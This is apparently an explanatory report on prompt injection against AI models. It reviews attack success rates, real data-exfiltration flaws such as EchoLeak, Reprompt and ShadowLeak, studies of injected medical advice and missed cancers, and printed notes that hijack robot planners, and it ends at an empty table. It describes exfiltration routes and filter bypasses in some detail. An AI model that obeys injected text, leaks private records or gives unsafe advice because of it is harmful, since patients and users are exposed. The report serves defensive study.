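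Different tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. In OpenAI's tests of indirect attacks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, the Luna version of GPT-5.6 did best, with 2.94 percent of attacks succeeding, compared with 3.77 percent for Sol. When Anthropic ran its selection of Gray Swan's attacks, Luna did worst, with 43.9 percent succeeding within 15 attempts, compared with 20.0 percent for Sol. Results also vary with the kind of work. Against Mythos 5, 0.45 percent of attempts succeeded in the coding test and 29.7 percent in the browser test without filters.

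Anthropic has an interest in the comparison with its competitors, so an outside test is useful. Gray Swan now publishes its own tracker, which it says it funds independently. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 percent of the time within 15 attacks, with Anthropic's models close behind. The figure was 94.3 percent for Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, 64.7 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. On these figures, a hospital that chose an open model to keep patient records on its own computers could end up with one that is far easier to hijack.

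### Why fixed tests overstate protection

Someone who writes a fixed attack has to guess what will work, and usually writes it against an earlier model. Once researchers publish the attacks, developers can train on them or on similar ones, which raises scores whether or not the model has learned anything general. OpenAI has dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them, and Anthropic has retired one for the same reason.

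Even a new set of attacks gives an advantage to models it wasn't developed against. Anthropic chose attacks that worked on several models, but it still warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result isn't comparable with the others, because people in the competition had developed attacks against that model. The other models faced attacks refined against a different target, whereas a real attacker would refine them against the system in use.

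In the competition, where participants could adjust their attacks, 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models, with success rates from 0.5 to 8.5 percent depending on the model (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Specialists have had much more success against published defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that got past most of twelve defences, including spotlighting, StruQ and a version of SecAlign, more than 90 percent of the time, although the original evaluations of most of them found success rates near zero. The zero for learned delimiters is the same kind of result as those original evaluations, and it deserves the same caution until someone attacks the method seriously.

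Anthropic's coding test is closer to a real attack, but its attacker is stronger than a real one in some ways and weaker in others. It practised on the exact scenarios in the test and had 200 attempts at each, which few outsiders could manage. But it practised against earlier models and did not refine its attacks against Opus 5.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

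1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 0.1 percent and 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^1000, the 63 percent mentioned earlier. For small p, the chance reaches roughly 63 percent after 1/p attempts, so if a model is ten times harder to hijack, it takes about ten times as many attempts to reach the same chance.

The formula also shows the limits of a perfect score as evidence. If Anthropic's two filters failed in 1 percent of scenarios like the 129 it tested, they would still pass all 129 about 27 percent of the time.

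Real attempts are not independent, and in published tests the chance of at least one success rises more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test in which one strong attack succeeded 4.7 percent of the time. At that rate, independent attempts would give a 38 percent chance of at least one success after ten attempts and 99 percent after a hundred, but the measured figures were 33.6 and 63 percent. In the coding test of Opus 5, independent attempts would have succeeded in about 27 of the 40 scenarios, but the attacker succeeded in 13.

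The likely reason is that scenarios differ in difficulty and an average hides this. If an attacker can never hijack nine out of ten pipelines but succeeds in 2 percent of attempts on the tenth, the average success rate is 0.2 percent. From that average, the formula gives an 86 percent chance of success after 1,000 attempts on a pipeline. The actual chance is zero for nine of the pipelines and nearly 100 percent for the tenth. An operator cannot tell from a published average which kind of pipeline it has.

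Attempts can also depend on one another in ways that help the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better on the next attempt, and one who finds a text that works can send it again, to the same hospital or to every hospital with the same assistant. If the model is open or anyone can rent it, the attacker may not need the hospital's system for practice. But repeated attempts also make detection more likely, as Anthropic points out. The hospital might notice a run of odd letters and block the sender.

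Filters reduce the risk from repeated attacks but do not remove it. According to VentureBeat, when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

### What a lower rate is worth

Even if a lower success rate only delays an attacker, the delay is useful when the operator is watching for attacks. In Anthropic's fixed test, single attempts succeeded 3.1 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.2 percent of the time against Opus 5. If each attempt also carried a 1 percent chance that the hospital would notice and permanently shut the attacker out, the attacker would have about a three-in-four chance of succeeding first against GPT-5.6 Sol and about a one-in-six chance against Opus 5. Many attackers will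 also give up or look for an easier target if they expect to need hundreds of attempts.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) takes a similar position, that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general but developers are getting better at blocking particular cases. Lower rates also help with instructions that nobody planted, such as those in a GP's letter, because these don't adapt to the defence. That benefit is harder to measure because the developers' tests use hostile instructions.

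The benefit of a lower success rate also depends on how much harm one successful attack can do. If each one misplaces a single patient in the queue, cutting the rate by 90% prevents about 90% of the harm. But the hospital's assistant can open every patient's record, so a single successful attack might expose many records.

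## How a boundary failure exposes private data

When an injected instruction makes a hospital's assistant misbehave, a patient's record is exposed only if it reaches someone who shouldn't have it. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can send information out.

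### The three conditions in the hospital

Suppose someone wants to see a neighbour's medical history. They send the hospital a plausible referral letter about themselves that includes instructions for the assistant. If the model follows these instructions, it searches the patient records for the neighbour, and the software returns the neighbour's diagnoses and test results as text. The model then sends them in a message to the address given in the letter. Nobody checks routine messages to referring practices, so the neighbour's history leaves the hospital while the nurse reads a summary of what appears to be an ordinary referral.

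Without the record search, the model could still obey the passage and send a message, but it would have only the letter's contents to send, which the writer already knows. (This assumes that the software clears the model's input between letters. Otherwise, the model could also send the previous patient's letter.) Without outgoing messages, the model might still open the neighbour's file and copy part of it into the nurse's summary, which would breach confidentiality inside the hospital, but the writer would receive nothing. If the assistant read only text by hospital staff, the passage would never reach it, but the hospital cannot choose that option because the assistant's job is to read letters from outside.

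Training and filters make the model less likely to follow the passage. Removing one of the three conditions stops this leak even if the model always follows the passage.

Removing only part of a condition can still leave private data exposed. If the search tool could open only the record of the patient named in the letter, a letter about someone else would no longer expose the neighbour's record, but the attacker could still pose as a GP and send a letter referring the neighbour.

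The routes by which data can leave are the hardest to list completely. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, load an image or show the user a link to click. Even a route that carries very little information can expose private data. If the assistant could send only one of eight standard replies, each reply would carry at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. That is far too little for a medical history, but one bit is enough to reveal whether the neighbour has a particular diagnosis.

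Users often create the dangerous combination by connecting tools from different suppliers, none of whom knows what else the agent can reach. A single tool can also create it, as in Willison's example of a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. The connector could read private code and public reports that anyone can file, and it could publish changes where an attacker could see them.

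### Flaws that researchers found in products

Security researchers have shown leaks of this kind in widely used assistants. Aim Security found EchoLeak, which Ravia (2025) describes in detail in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. Two more cases became public in January 2026. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* reports a flaw that Miggo Security found in Google's assistant Gemini, and Varonis' *Reprompt* describes one that the company found in a Microsoft assistant.

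| | EchoLeak | Gemini calendar flaw | Reprompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Gemini with Google Calendar | Copilot Personal |
| What it could read | Mailbox, files, internal sites, Teams chats | The user's calendar, including private meetings | Personal details, past conversations, recently used files |
| How the attacker's text arrived | Email | Calendar invitation | Link to Copilot |
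| Outward route | Image that the browser loads | New calendar event | Web request |
| What the user had to do | Ask Copilot an ordinary question | Ask about their schedule | Click once |
| What the vendor did | Fixed it on its servers, reportedly with new limits on links, images and outside email | Fixed it, no details reported | Patched it, no details reported |

EchoLeak is the best documented of the three. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Aim told Microsoft about it in January 2025, Microsoft deployed a fix in May, and both made it public on 11 June. It is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives two severity ratings for it, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database.

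Copilot could not send email on its own, but it could leak data by putting an image in its answer. A browser loads an image by requesting it from a web address, and if that address contains private data, whoever runs the receiving server can read it. The hospital would have the same problem if it stopped the assistant from sending messages but showed the nurse's summary on a page that loads images from anywhere.

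Microsoft had anticipated much of this, so Aim had to get past several safeguards. A classifier checked incoming text for injections, but the email read like instructions to an employee and never mentioned an AI. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed some link formats. The browser loaded images only from approved sites, but one of those was a Microsoft service that would forward requests to any address. Copilot normally names its sources, but the researchers got it to leave out the email. The image loophole was an ordinary software design failure and the missing source was a failure of the model, so a better injection classifier would not have directly fixed either.

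Sources conflict on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to Aim's knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, a page of answers for customers, states that organisations can configure Copilot to ignore outside email, which would have removed the untrusted content from this attack. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft's patches reportedly introduced options of this kind, which may explain the difference. If so, the setting came too late to help against EchoLeak. The setting also stops Copilot from answering questions about email from the organisation's own customers.

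In the Gemini case, private data leaked through a calendar event rather than a message. Gemini gave a harmless answer to the user's question about their schedule, but also created an event containing a summary of their private meetings. Miggo told The Hacker News that the attacker could see the new event in many companies' calendar configurations, while SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) says this was true of some. A hospital could expose data the same way if its assistant wrote notes in a shared record that the referring practice can open through a portal.

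Reprompt instead delivered the untrusted text through a link to Copilot. Such links can contain a question, which Copilot runs as if the user had typed it. An attacker only had to get the user to click a genuine Microsoft link. Copilot then fetched further instructions from the attacker's server and sent back a little more data each time, even after the user had closed the chat. Marking documents and search results as untrusted would not have caught the first instruction, because it arrived as user input.

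Researchers have found similar flaws in many products. Willison's list starts with ChatGPT in April 2023 and includes assistants from Google, Amazon, Slack and Anthropic. This makes it hard to accept Reddy and Gujral's claim that EchoLeak was the first known case of an injection causing "concrete data exfiltration in a production AI system". EchoLeak was more plausibly the first to work without the user clicking anything or pointing the assistant to the attacker's text, though the user still had to ask Copilot something that made it retrieve the attacker's email.

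### What a fix changes

Vendors promptly fixed almost all the flaws on Willison's list, usually by blocking the route by which data left the system. This is sensible because vendors can block a kind of link with ordinary code but cannot make the model ignore every injection. However, the model can still access private data and still reads untrusted content, so anyone who finds another way to send data out can exploit the system again.

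Attacks that expose private data have reappeared in new forms more than once. In ShadowLeak, researchers hid text in an email and made ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, connected to Gmail, send private data from the inbox to their server. The Hacker News reports that a later variant, ZombieAgent, sent data out one character at a time by choosing from a list of web addresses prepared in advance. A rule against writing private data into a web address would not stop this, because each address is harmless and only the sequence of choices reveals the data. Varonis wrote in January that the Reprompt attack did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for companies, but announced in June that it had found a similar attack on Copilot Enterprise Search. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, accepts that indirect injection requires ongoing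 work rather than a single fix.

Researchers demonstrated all of these attacks and reported the flaws so that vendors could fix them. The demonstrations prove that real products could leak data, but not that criminals stole any. Microsoft reported no known exploitation of EchoLeak against customers, and the accounts of the Gemini flaw and Reprompt name no victims.

The lack of known victims is weaker evidence that no one was harmed than it would be for a stolen laptop, because some of these leaks leave few traces a customer could find. In ShadowLeak, the request came from OpenAI's servers, not the user's computer, so the customer's own monitoring could have missed it. In EchoLeak, an employee would at most have noticed what looked like a broken image. The vendor's logs might show more, but the customer depends on the vendor to check them.

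### A leak from a chatbot's memory

*An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (Yang, Na and Choi, 2026) examines how much an attacker can do by controlling only a web page. The target is an ordinary chatbot that remembers facts about its user and can open web pages. The user finds a page through a search engine and asks the chatbot to summarise it. The page looks harmless in a browser but contains text that only the chatbot is likely to notice.

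Their first experiment measured how often ChatGPT 5.3 followed the injected text under two techniques, both tested in Korean. An older technique, which makes it look as if the model has already finished the user's task, succeeded in 4 of 136 attempts (3 percent). Their own technique presents the user's request and the start of the page as a worked example, so that the model takes the attacker's text as the real task. It succeeded in 121 of 168 attempts (72 percent).

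The gap is far too large to be due to chance, and it supports the earlier point about fixed tests. Testing the chatbot only with the older technique would have suggested that it resisted 97 percent of injections. But the 72 percent figure comes from one chatbot and one kind of request, which the attacker has to predict. The researchers also noticed that small changes in tone affected the results.

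The second experiment tested the whole attack, from the planted page to the data theft, on ChatGPT 5.2. The chatbot opened the planted page, which led it to a second page with text designed to overcome its safety training. It then requested a third address, which contained the user's birthday. The researchers read this invented birthday in their own server's log, which records all three requests within five seconds.

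This was a proof of concept, and Yang and colleagues give no success rate for it. The 72 percent success rate is for the injection alone. If the remaining steps worked half the time, the whole chain would succeed about 36 percent of the time. If they worked one time in ten, it would succeed about 7 percent of the time. Both figures assume that the injection worked equally often on the model in the second experiment. OpenAI has since trained newer models against injection, so neither experiment shows how well its current chatbot would resist the attack.

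The design of the chain matters more to operators than the percentages. Web browsing supplied two of the three conditions, because opening a page brings in untrusted content and requesting a page can send data out. The chatbot's memory supplied the third, private data. A hospital that let its assistant look up drug guidelines on the open web would therefore give it a new way to send data out, even though the tool seems only to read.

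### Injections on the open web

Researchers have also looked for injections that other people planted. In a study published in April 2026, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the archive collects two to three billion pages a month and covers blogs, forums and comment sections. Google left social media for a later study. SecurityWeek reports that Google first searched for known patterns of injected text, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false alarms. Many of the matches were false alarms because research papers and security blogs quote injections to explain them.

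Many of the remaining injections were pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away from a site or improve its search ranking, or helpful guidance for agents. A small number were written to make an agent send out data, in one case a computer's password file and login keys. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's finding that few attackers used the more advanced methods researchers had published in 2025. Google took this as a sign that attackers had not yet turned that research into attacks at scale.

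In the same week, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* reported ten injections that the security company Forcepoint had found on live websites. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, the attackers' aims included financial fraud, destroying data and stealing the keys that programs use to access online services. Ten examples show that people are trying such attacks, but not how common they are. Sewani also told the magazine that the impact grows with the agent's privileges, and that a browser assistant that can only summarise is low-risk. That is right for data theft if the assistant has no way to send data out, but EchoLeak showed that a displayed summary can provide one.

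*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026), an academic survey from the same month, also concludes that such text is already on the web. It describes the text as a growing source of tension between automated systems and the sites they read, which fits Google's finding that some site owners use injections to keep agents out.

A survey of web pages can count planted injections, but it can't show how many people lost data. An injection exposes data only if an agent opens the page, follows its instructions, has access to data worth stealing and can send that data out. The survey counts an injection the same whether thousands of agents read the page or none do.

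The surveys may also miss the attacks that matter most to a hospital. Common Crawl does not contain private emails, calendar invitations or referral letters, and the attacks on Copilot and Gemini came through channels like these. A search for known patterns finds crude injections more easily than careful ones. Aim's email to Copilot got past Microsoft's classifier because it looked like ordinary office correspondence, and similar text on a web page could escape a pattern search for the same reason. So although the surveys are good evidence that people plant injections, they cannot reliably be used to estimate how many skilled attackers there are.

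### When the model is the privacy control

Some organisations use a language model to protect private data. A redactor removes names and other identifying details from a document before someone else sees it. A de-identifier does this for a whole collection, such as medical records needed for research, and often replaces the details with invented ones. An access gate decides whether a person or program may see a document.

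A language model that redacts documents can meet all three conditions for a leak without having any tools. The document contains private data, and it is also untrusted content if anyone outside the organisation wrote part of it. The model's output can carry private data out, because the redacted version is meant for people who are not allowed to see the original. The organisation cannot remove any of these conditions entirely without giving up the task.

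Suppose the hospital wants to share its referral letters with a university and has a model replace all identifying details. A sentence in a letter might make the model leave the details in, or treat the letter as already anonymous. Few patients would want to expose their own data, but a doctor might have written "Please keep the patient's name and date of birth on all copies" as a normal request to a colleague. The risk is greater if the model receives several letters at once, because text in one letter can then affect how it treats the others.

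A redactor can also fail by answering questions in the text. If a patient's letter includes "Can you tell me when my next appointment is?", the redactor should copy the question unchanged, but a model that also has the appointment list in its input might answer it and so add private data that the letter never contained. A model might also drop sentences that look like instructions, which would protect privacy but damage the record.

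Models' failures on SEP and on paraphrasing commands suggest that a model may also act on text it is supposed to redact, because redaction also requires transforming text without acting on it. But neither test measured redaction, so their failure rates can't be used to estimate how often it would fail. A model trained specifically to redact may do much better. Some redactors only label each word as identifying or not, and ordinary code then removes the identifying words. Such a model cannot answer a question in the text, although unusual text may still make it mislabel a name.

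Injection would add to the mistakes that redactors make anyway. If a redactor catches 99 percent of identifying details and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it removes all the details from a letter containing 20 of them is 0.99^20, or about 82 percent. A successful injection can make the model leave in all 20 at once, so the mistakes are no longer independent. The average error rate on ordinary letters would therefore be a poor guide to how the redactor handles letters that contain instructions, and the hospital would have to test those separately.

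The Reprompt attack involved a similar safeguard in Copilot, which could remove sensitive data from a web request before sending it. Varonis tested this with a secret phrase and found that Copilot removed the phrase from the first request but left it in when it repeated the request. The case shows that a redactor protects only the output that passes through it. Varonis suspects that Microsoft checked only the first request to save time. If Varonis is right, the case reveals little about whether a model can redact text that contains instructions, because the safeguard failed when Copilot did not apply it to the repeated request.

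Access gates are also weak because the person asking for access often writes the text that the gate judges. Microsoft's injection classifier was such a gate, and it let Aim's email through. Google's defences against malicious prompts also failed to stop the calendar invitation. SiliconANGLE explains that the invitation's instructions looked plausible in isolation and became harmful only when Gemini carried them out with its own permissions.

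A gate can also fail without any injection. Suppose a model decides whether the hospital may send a test result to someone who claims to be the patient's new GP. The model could accept a false claim, just as it could accept a false warning sign in a referral letter. A registration record shows whether the person is the patient's GP, and the hospital's software can look it up without using the model.

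## How a boundary failure becomes a safety failure

A gate that wrongly releases a test result exposes private data. A similar mistake can injure someone when the model's output is a treatment, a diagnosis or a steering command. Such an injury requires only one of the three conditions for a leak, the untrusted content.

A model that follows an injected instruction can hurt people when it advises someone, decides what passes a check, or directs equipment. These roles differ mainly in what can stop a bad output from causing harm. Someone who receives bad advice can doubt it or ask a doctor. When the model decides what passes a check, human reviewers often look only at what it stopped, so they are unlikely to catch something it wrongly passed. A machine carries out a command within seconds unless another system prevents it.

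The hospital's assistant advises the nurse when it summarises a letter. It comes close to acting as a check when it marks a letter as routine, because she reaches those letters last. It does not control any equipment.

### Advice to patients

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025), Lee, Jun and colleagues tested whether injected text could make chatbots recommend unsafe treatments. They wrote 12 scenarios, and five clinicians agreed on how much harm the bad advice in each could do. The clinicians rated the potential harm as moderate for recommending red ginseng for high blood pressure, because it could delay proper care. They rated it as extremely high for recommending oxycodone, a strong opioid, for a tension headache, and for recommending thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy.

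Each dialogue between the simulated patient and the model had six turns. The patient described a complaint, an assessment followed, and in the third turn the patient asked for treatment. In half of the dialogues, the researchers' software added hidden instructions to that request, telling the model to make an unsafe recommendation. For the moderate and high levels of harm, the instructions used the patient's details to make the recommendation seem plausible. For the extremely high level, they cited invented studies or guidelines. An attack succeeded if the model gave the unsafe recommendation in the fourth turn. The patient then asked about safety, and the researchers checked whether the unsafe recommendation persisted in the sixth turn.

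Three small commercial models each went through every scenario three times with an injection and three times without, for 108 dialogues of each kind. The injections succeeded in 102 of 108 dialogues (94.4 percent), while the models gave unsafe recommendations in 4 of the 108 control dialogues. Injections succeeded every time against GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. They succeeded in 30 of 36 dialogues against Claude 3 Haiku, which refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts.

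The bad advice persisted to the sixth turn in 75 of the 108 dialogues. It persisted in half of the opioid dialogues, but the models also repeated mildly inappropriate opioid advice in 10 of 36 dialogues without an attack, so the injection explains only part of that figure. Ginseng advice persisted most often, in 41 of 45 dialogues. It is also the easiest to act on, since a patient can buy ginseng in a shop but can get thalidomide only if a prescriber and a pharmacist make the same mistake.

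Lee and colleagues then tried the thalidomide scenario on three flagship models of 2025, this time adding the hidden instructions to the patient's first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in five of five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in four of five. In the fifth, Claude took up the injected content at first and then corrected itself. Without the injection, none of the models recommended the drug in five runs each. Fourteen failures in 15 runs against none in 15 leave little doubt that the injection had an effect, but the samples are too small to give a rate for any one model. At the 95 percent confidence level, the true rate could be as low as 48 percent for a model that failed five of five runs, and 28 percent for one that failed four of five.

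The larger limitation is that both experiments put the hidden text in the user's own message, as a malicious browser extension could by rewriting what the patient typed. Models are supposed to follow the user, so a model that perfectly separated instructions from documents could still have failed. The results show that these models' medical safeguards failed when the text appeared to come from a determined user, but they are weaker evidence of what a sentence in a referral letter would do. No real patients took part, and no clinician reviewed the advice as the models produced it.

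Some of the published counts also conflict. The paper lists four scenarios at the high level of harm and five at the extremely high level. With nine dialogues per scenario, the totals should be 36 and 45, but the results reverse them. The two labels were probably swapped, because switching them back makes the totals consistent with the refusals, of which three were for thalidomide and three for oxycodone as a cough treatment, a high-harm scenario. If so, the success rate in the most dangerous scenarios was 42 of 45, or 93.3 percent, not the 91.7 percent in the abstract. The paper also reports four unsafe controls, but its breakdown by scenario type shows only one. These conflicts don't change the overall findings, but the figures for separate harm levels should be used with care.

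### Advice to clinicians

A clinician with enough time is better able than a patient to notice bad advice. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, used notes on real intensive-care patients from an American hospital. They asked models whether each patient should have a COVID-19 vaccine, which drugs to prescribe and which tests to order, then asked again with a malicious instruction added to the prompt. The table gives the share of about 200 test notes for which each model made a given recommendation, with and without that instruction.

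| Model | COVID-19 vaccine | Dangerous drug combination | MRI scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100.0% → 4.0% | 0.5% → 80.6% | 24.9% → 88.6% |
| GPT-4o | 88.1% → 6.5% | 1.0% → 61.2% | 29.9% → 93.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.5% → 2.5% | 3.0% → 86.0% | 36.0% → 95.5% |
| PMC-Llama 13B | 36.0% → 11.9% | 2.5% → 11.4% | 6.5% → 16.9% |

The attacked models also gave reasons for their answers, such as why a patient's condition made the vaccine risky. A busy reader is less likely to dismiss a wrong answer when it comes with a plausible reason. Yang and colleagues found outputs recommending ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers.

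PMC-Llama, a model trained on medical text, appears the most robust, but the researchers attribute this to its generally poor understanding of instructions. Gemma-2B's good separation score was partly due to a similar weakness.

As a test of the instruction boundary, this experiment is even further from the hospital's problem than the chatbot study. The malicious text sat in the operator's part of the prompt, which models are trained to obey above everything else. The experiment therefore shows what could happen if a hospital bought an assistant from a supplier whose prompt it could not see, not that a patient's note can take over the model that reads it. The researchers' main advice is therefore to make all prompts visible to users.

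Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, came closer to that case by putting instructions inside the material itself. They tested vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on 18 images of confirmed cancers, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and tissue slides. The models had to describe each image and report anything abnormal. In 594 attacks, an instruction to call the organ healthy appeared in the prompt, in the image, or in another image shown just before it.

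The models missed many cancers even without an attack, and the injected instruction made them miss more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's miss rate rose from 17 to 57 percent, GPT-4o's from 22 to 89 percent, Claude 3 Opus's from 35 to 70 percent and Reka Core's from 41 to 92 percent. Some of the injected text was tiny or nearly the same colour as the background, so a doctor looking at the scan would probably not see it. Hiding the text made little difference to the attack on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but it weakened the attack on the two Claude models. With low-contrast text, Claude 3 Opus missed only 14 percent of cancers.

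These models date from 2024, and developers have since trained their successors against injected instructions, so the rates are a poor guide to current products. The attack route is still realistic because hospitals routinely receive scans from outside radiologists, just as the invented hospital receives scanned letters. Clusmann and colleagues recommend that human experts check critical decisions, but this safeguard depends on the expert looking at the scan. An expert who reads only the model's report will see nothing odd in its description of a healthy liver.

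A surgeon has much less time than a radiologist to check a model's answer. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested four models on 100 short clips of operations and colonoscopies, with questions such as whether the patient was bleeding, which phase the operation had reached and whether a polyp was visible. The attack was a small overlay in the corner of the video that imitated the output of another detection system and gave a false result. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 80 percent of the questions correctly without an attack and 50 percent when the overlay appeared throughout the clip. OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 65 to 24 percent with the overlay throughout, and to 39 percent with the overlay in only the last frame.

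When the overlay falsely reported no bleeding, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised real bleeding 77 percent of the time, down from 100 percent. When it reported bleeding in clips that had none, the open model Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 70 to 3 percent.

Zhang and colleagues call this prompt injection, but the overlay contained a false claim rather than an instruction, like a letter containing a made-up warning sign. A model that reads an operating theatre's displays is supposed to take account of what they show.

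They also conclude that staff watching the video are not a sufficient safeguard, since an attacker could make the overlay look like a normal equipment readout. That is plausible, but they tested only the models, not whether surgeons would notice the overlay. Whether staff are a sufficient safeguard probably depends on the task. A surgeon can see heavy bleeding whatever the model reports, but if the doctor and the model both overlook a polyp, it won't be removed.

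### Models that decide what passes

Organisations also use models to sort job applications, moderate posts, review research papers and read security logs. In these tasks, as with an access gate, the person being judged writes at least part of what the model reads. Even an intruder chooses some of what a security log records, such as the username typed at a failed login.

A model that screens job applications is unusually exposed to prompt injection. Someone who plants text on a web page has to hope that an agent will read it, but a job applicant knows that the model will read the application, can guess what the employer has asked about it, and wants one particular answer. The applicant also learns the outcome, an interview or a rejection, and can revise the text before trying the next employer.

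Passing a check is also easier than stealing a record, because the attacker only has to change one answer. Taking away the model's tools does not prevent this, just as it does not prevent a wrong priority at the hospital. Filters struggle with applications as they do with referral letters, because an honest applicant may also use imperatives to argue for acceptance.

Some wrong passes are merely unfair, but others are dangerous, such as when a moderator lets through a threat, a reviewer accepts an invented drug trial, or a log reader overlooks an intruder in a hospital's network. Wrong passes also tend to stay hidden, because people complain when a check wrongly stops them but not when it wrongly lets them through.

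Clusmann and colleagues tested one such check by giving the image and the first model's answer to a second copy of the model. They told the second copy to search the image for malicious content and either confirm the answer or write its own. This did not protect Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. Adding a sentence that reminded the model of its ethical duties cut the rate of successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8 to 27.8 percent, but it did not help the other three models either. The second copy had to look at the same image, so it was exposed to the same text that had misled the first. That text came from an outside attacker rather than someone under assessment, but a screening model is exposed in the same way because it must read the text to judge it.

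Checking only the first model's answer avoids that exposure but provides little evidence of tampering. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to tell their altered medical answers from clean ones, and its accuracy was below 1 percent. Guessing would score about 50 percent if the two kinds were equally common, so GPT-4 probably recognised almost none of the altered answers. An answer that advises against a vaccine and gives a medical reason looks much like a correct answer about a different patient.

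Before closing the abdomen, surgical teams check that no sponge or needle remains inside. Zhang and colleagues included this task, and without an attack all four models detected a sponge in at least 93 percent of runs. The researchers warn that a false overlay could lead a team to leave an object in the patient. If the nurses still do their own count, an attack on the model removes only the extra protection, but if they have stopped counting because the model is so often right, no other check remains to catch the error.

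### Robots, drones and vehicles

Some robots use a vision-language model as a planner. The model receives a camera image and a plain-language command, then decides what the robot should do next. Conventional software then moves the arm or turns the wheels. An attacker may be able to change what the robot does by placing a sign, sticker or note in view of the camera, without access to any of that software.

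In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) photographed fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets on a table under a robot arm, with a printed note in front of the baskets. They tested 20 notes and one harmless control across three table arrangements, three versions of the operator's command and three models, with ten trials of each combination, or 5,670 trials in all. They scored the plan that the model wrote, without moving the arm, and counted an attack as successful if the plan followed the note's instructions.

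Notes that looked like ordinary labels never misled the robot, but notes presented as coming from a system, an operator or a safety procedure did so in 57 to 80 percent of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Notes written to replace the sorting rule never worked when the operator had simply named a basket, but when the operator had spelled out the whole rule, they worked in 38 percent of trials on Gemini and 20 percent on GPT-4o. The more detailed instruction made the robot easier to mislead, perhaps because it included a rule that the note could replace.

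The models had usually noticed the operator's command. In 99.9 percent of the successful attacks, the explanation that came with the plan mentioned the note, often as a reason to disregard the command.

Samarakoon and colleagues also tried three defences. A warning in the prompt to ignore text in the scene reduced the attack success rate from 27.0 to 6.7 percent on GPT-4o and from 29.4 to 0.3 percent on Gemini. Asking the model in a separate call whether the plan matched the original command reduced the rate to 4.1 percent on GPT-4o and 2.9 percent on Gemini. Software that painted over all text in the image stopped every attack, but a robot that has to read medicine labels could not use it. The notes were fixed in advance, so the tests did not cover attackers who adapt to the defences.

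The second call, which checked the robot's plan, did much better than the supervisor did with the cancer images. The models and attacks differed, but so did what each had to check. The robot's checker only had to compare the plan with the operator's command, which the attacker could not alter. The medical supervisor had no trusted record of whether the patient had cancer, because that information was in the image. By the same reasoning, a second model could probably check whether the hospital's assistant has opened the right patient's record more reliably than it could check whether the assistant has chosen the right priority.

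Other researchers have tested such attacks in simulations and on real vehicles. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, used software to search for the wording and colours that made a sign most effective. They tested the signs on images for drone landing, driving and tracking a car from the air, then in a simulated flight, and finally on paper with a small robot car. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, assumed an attacker who does not know what the user has asked. Their printed text succeeded 70 to 98 percent of the time against ten models in simulated surroundings, and they also tested it on a real ground vehicle with a camera.

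| Experiment | What was real | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
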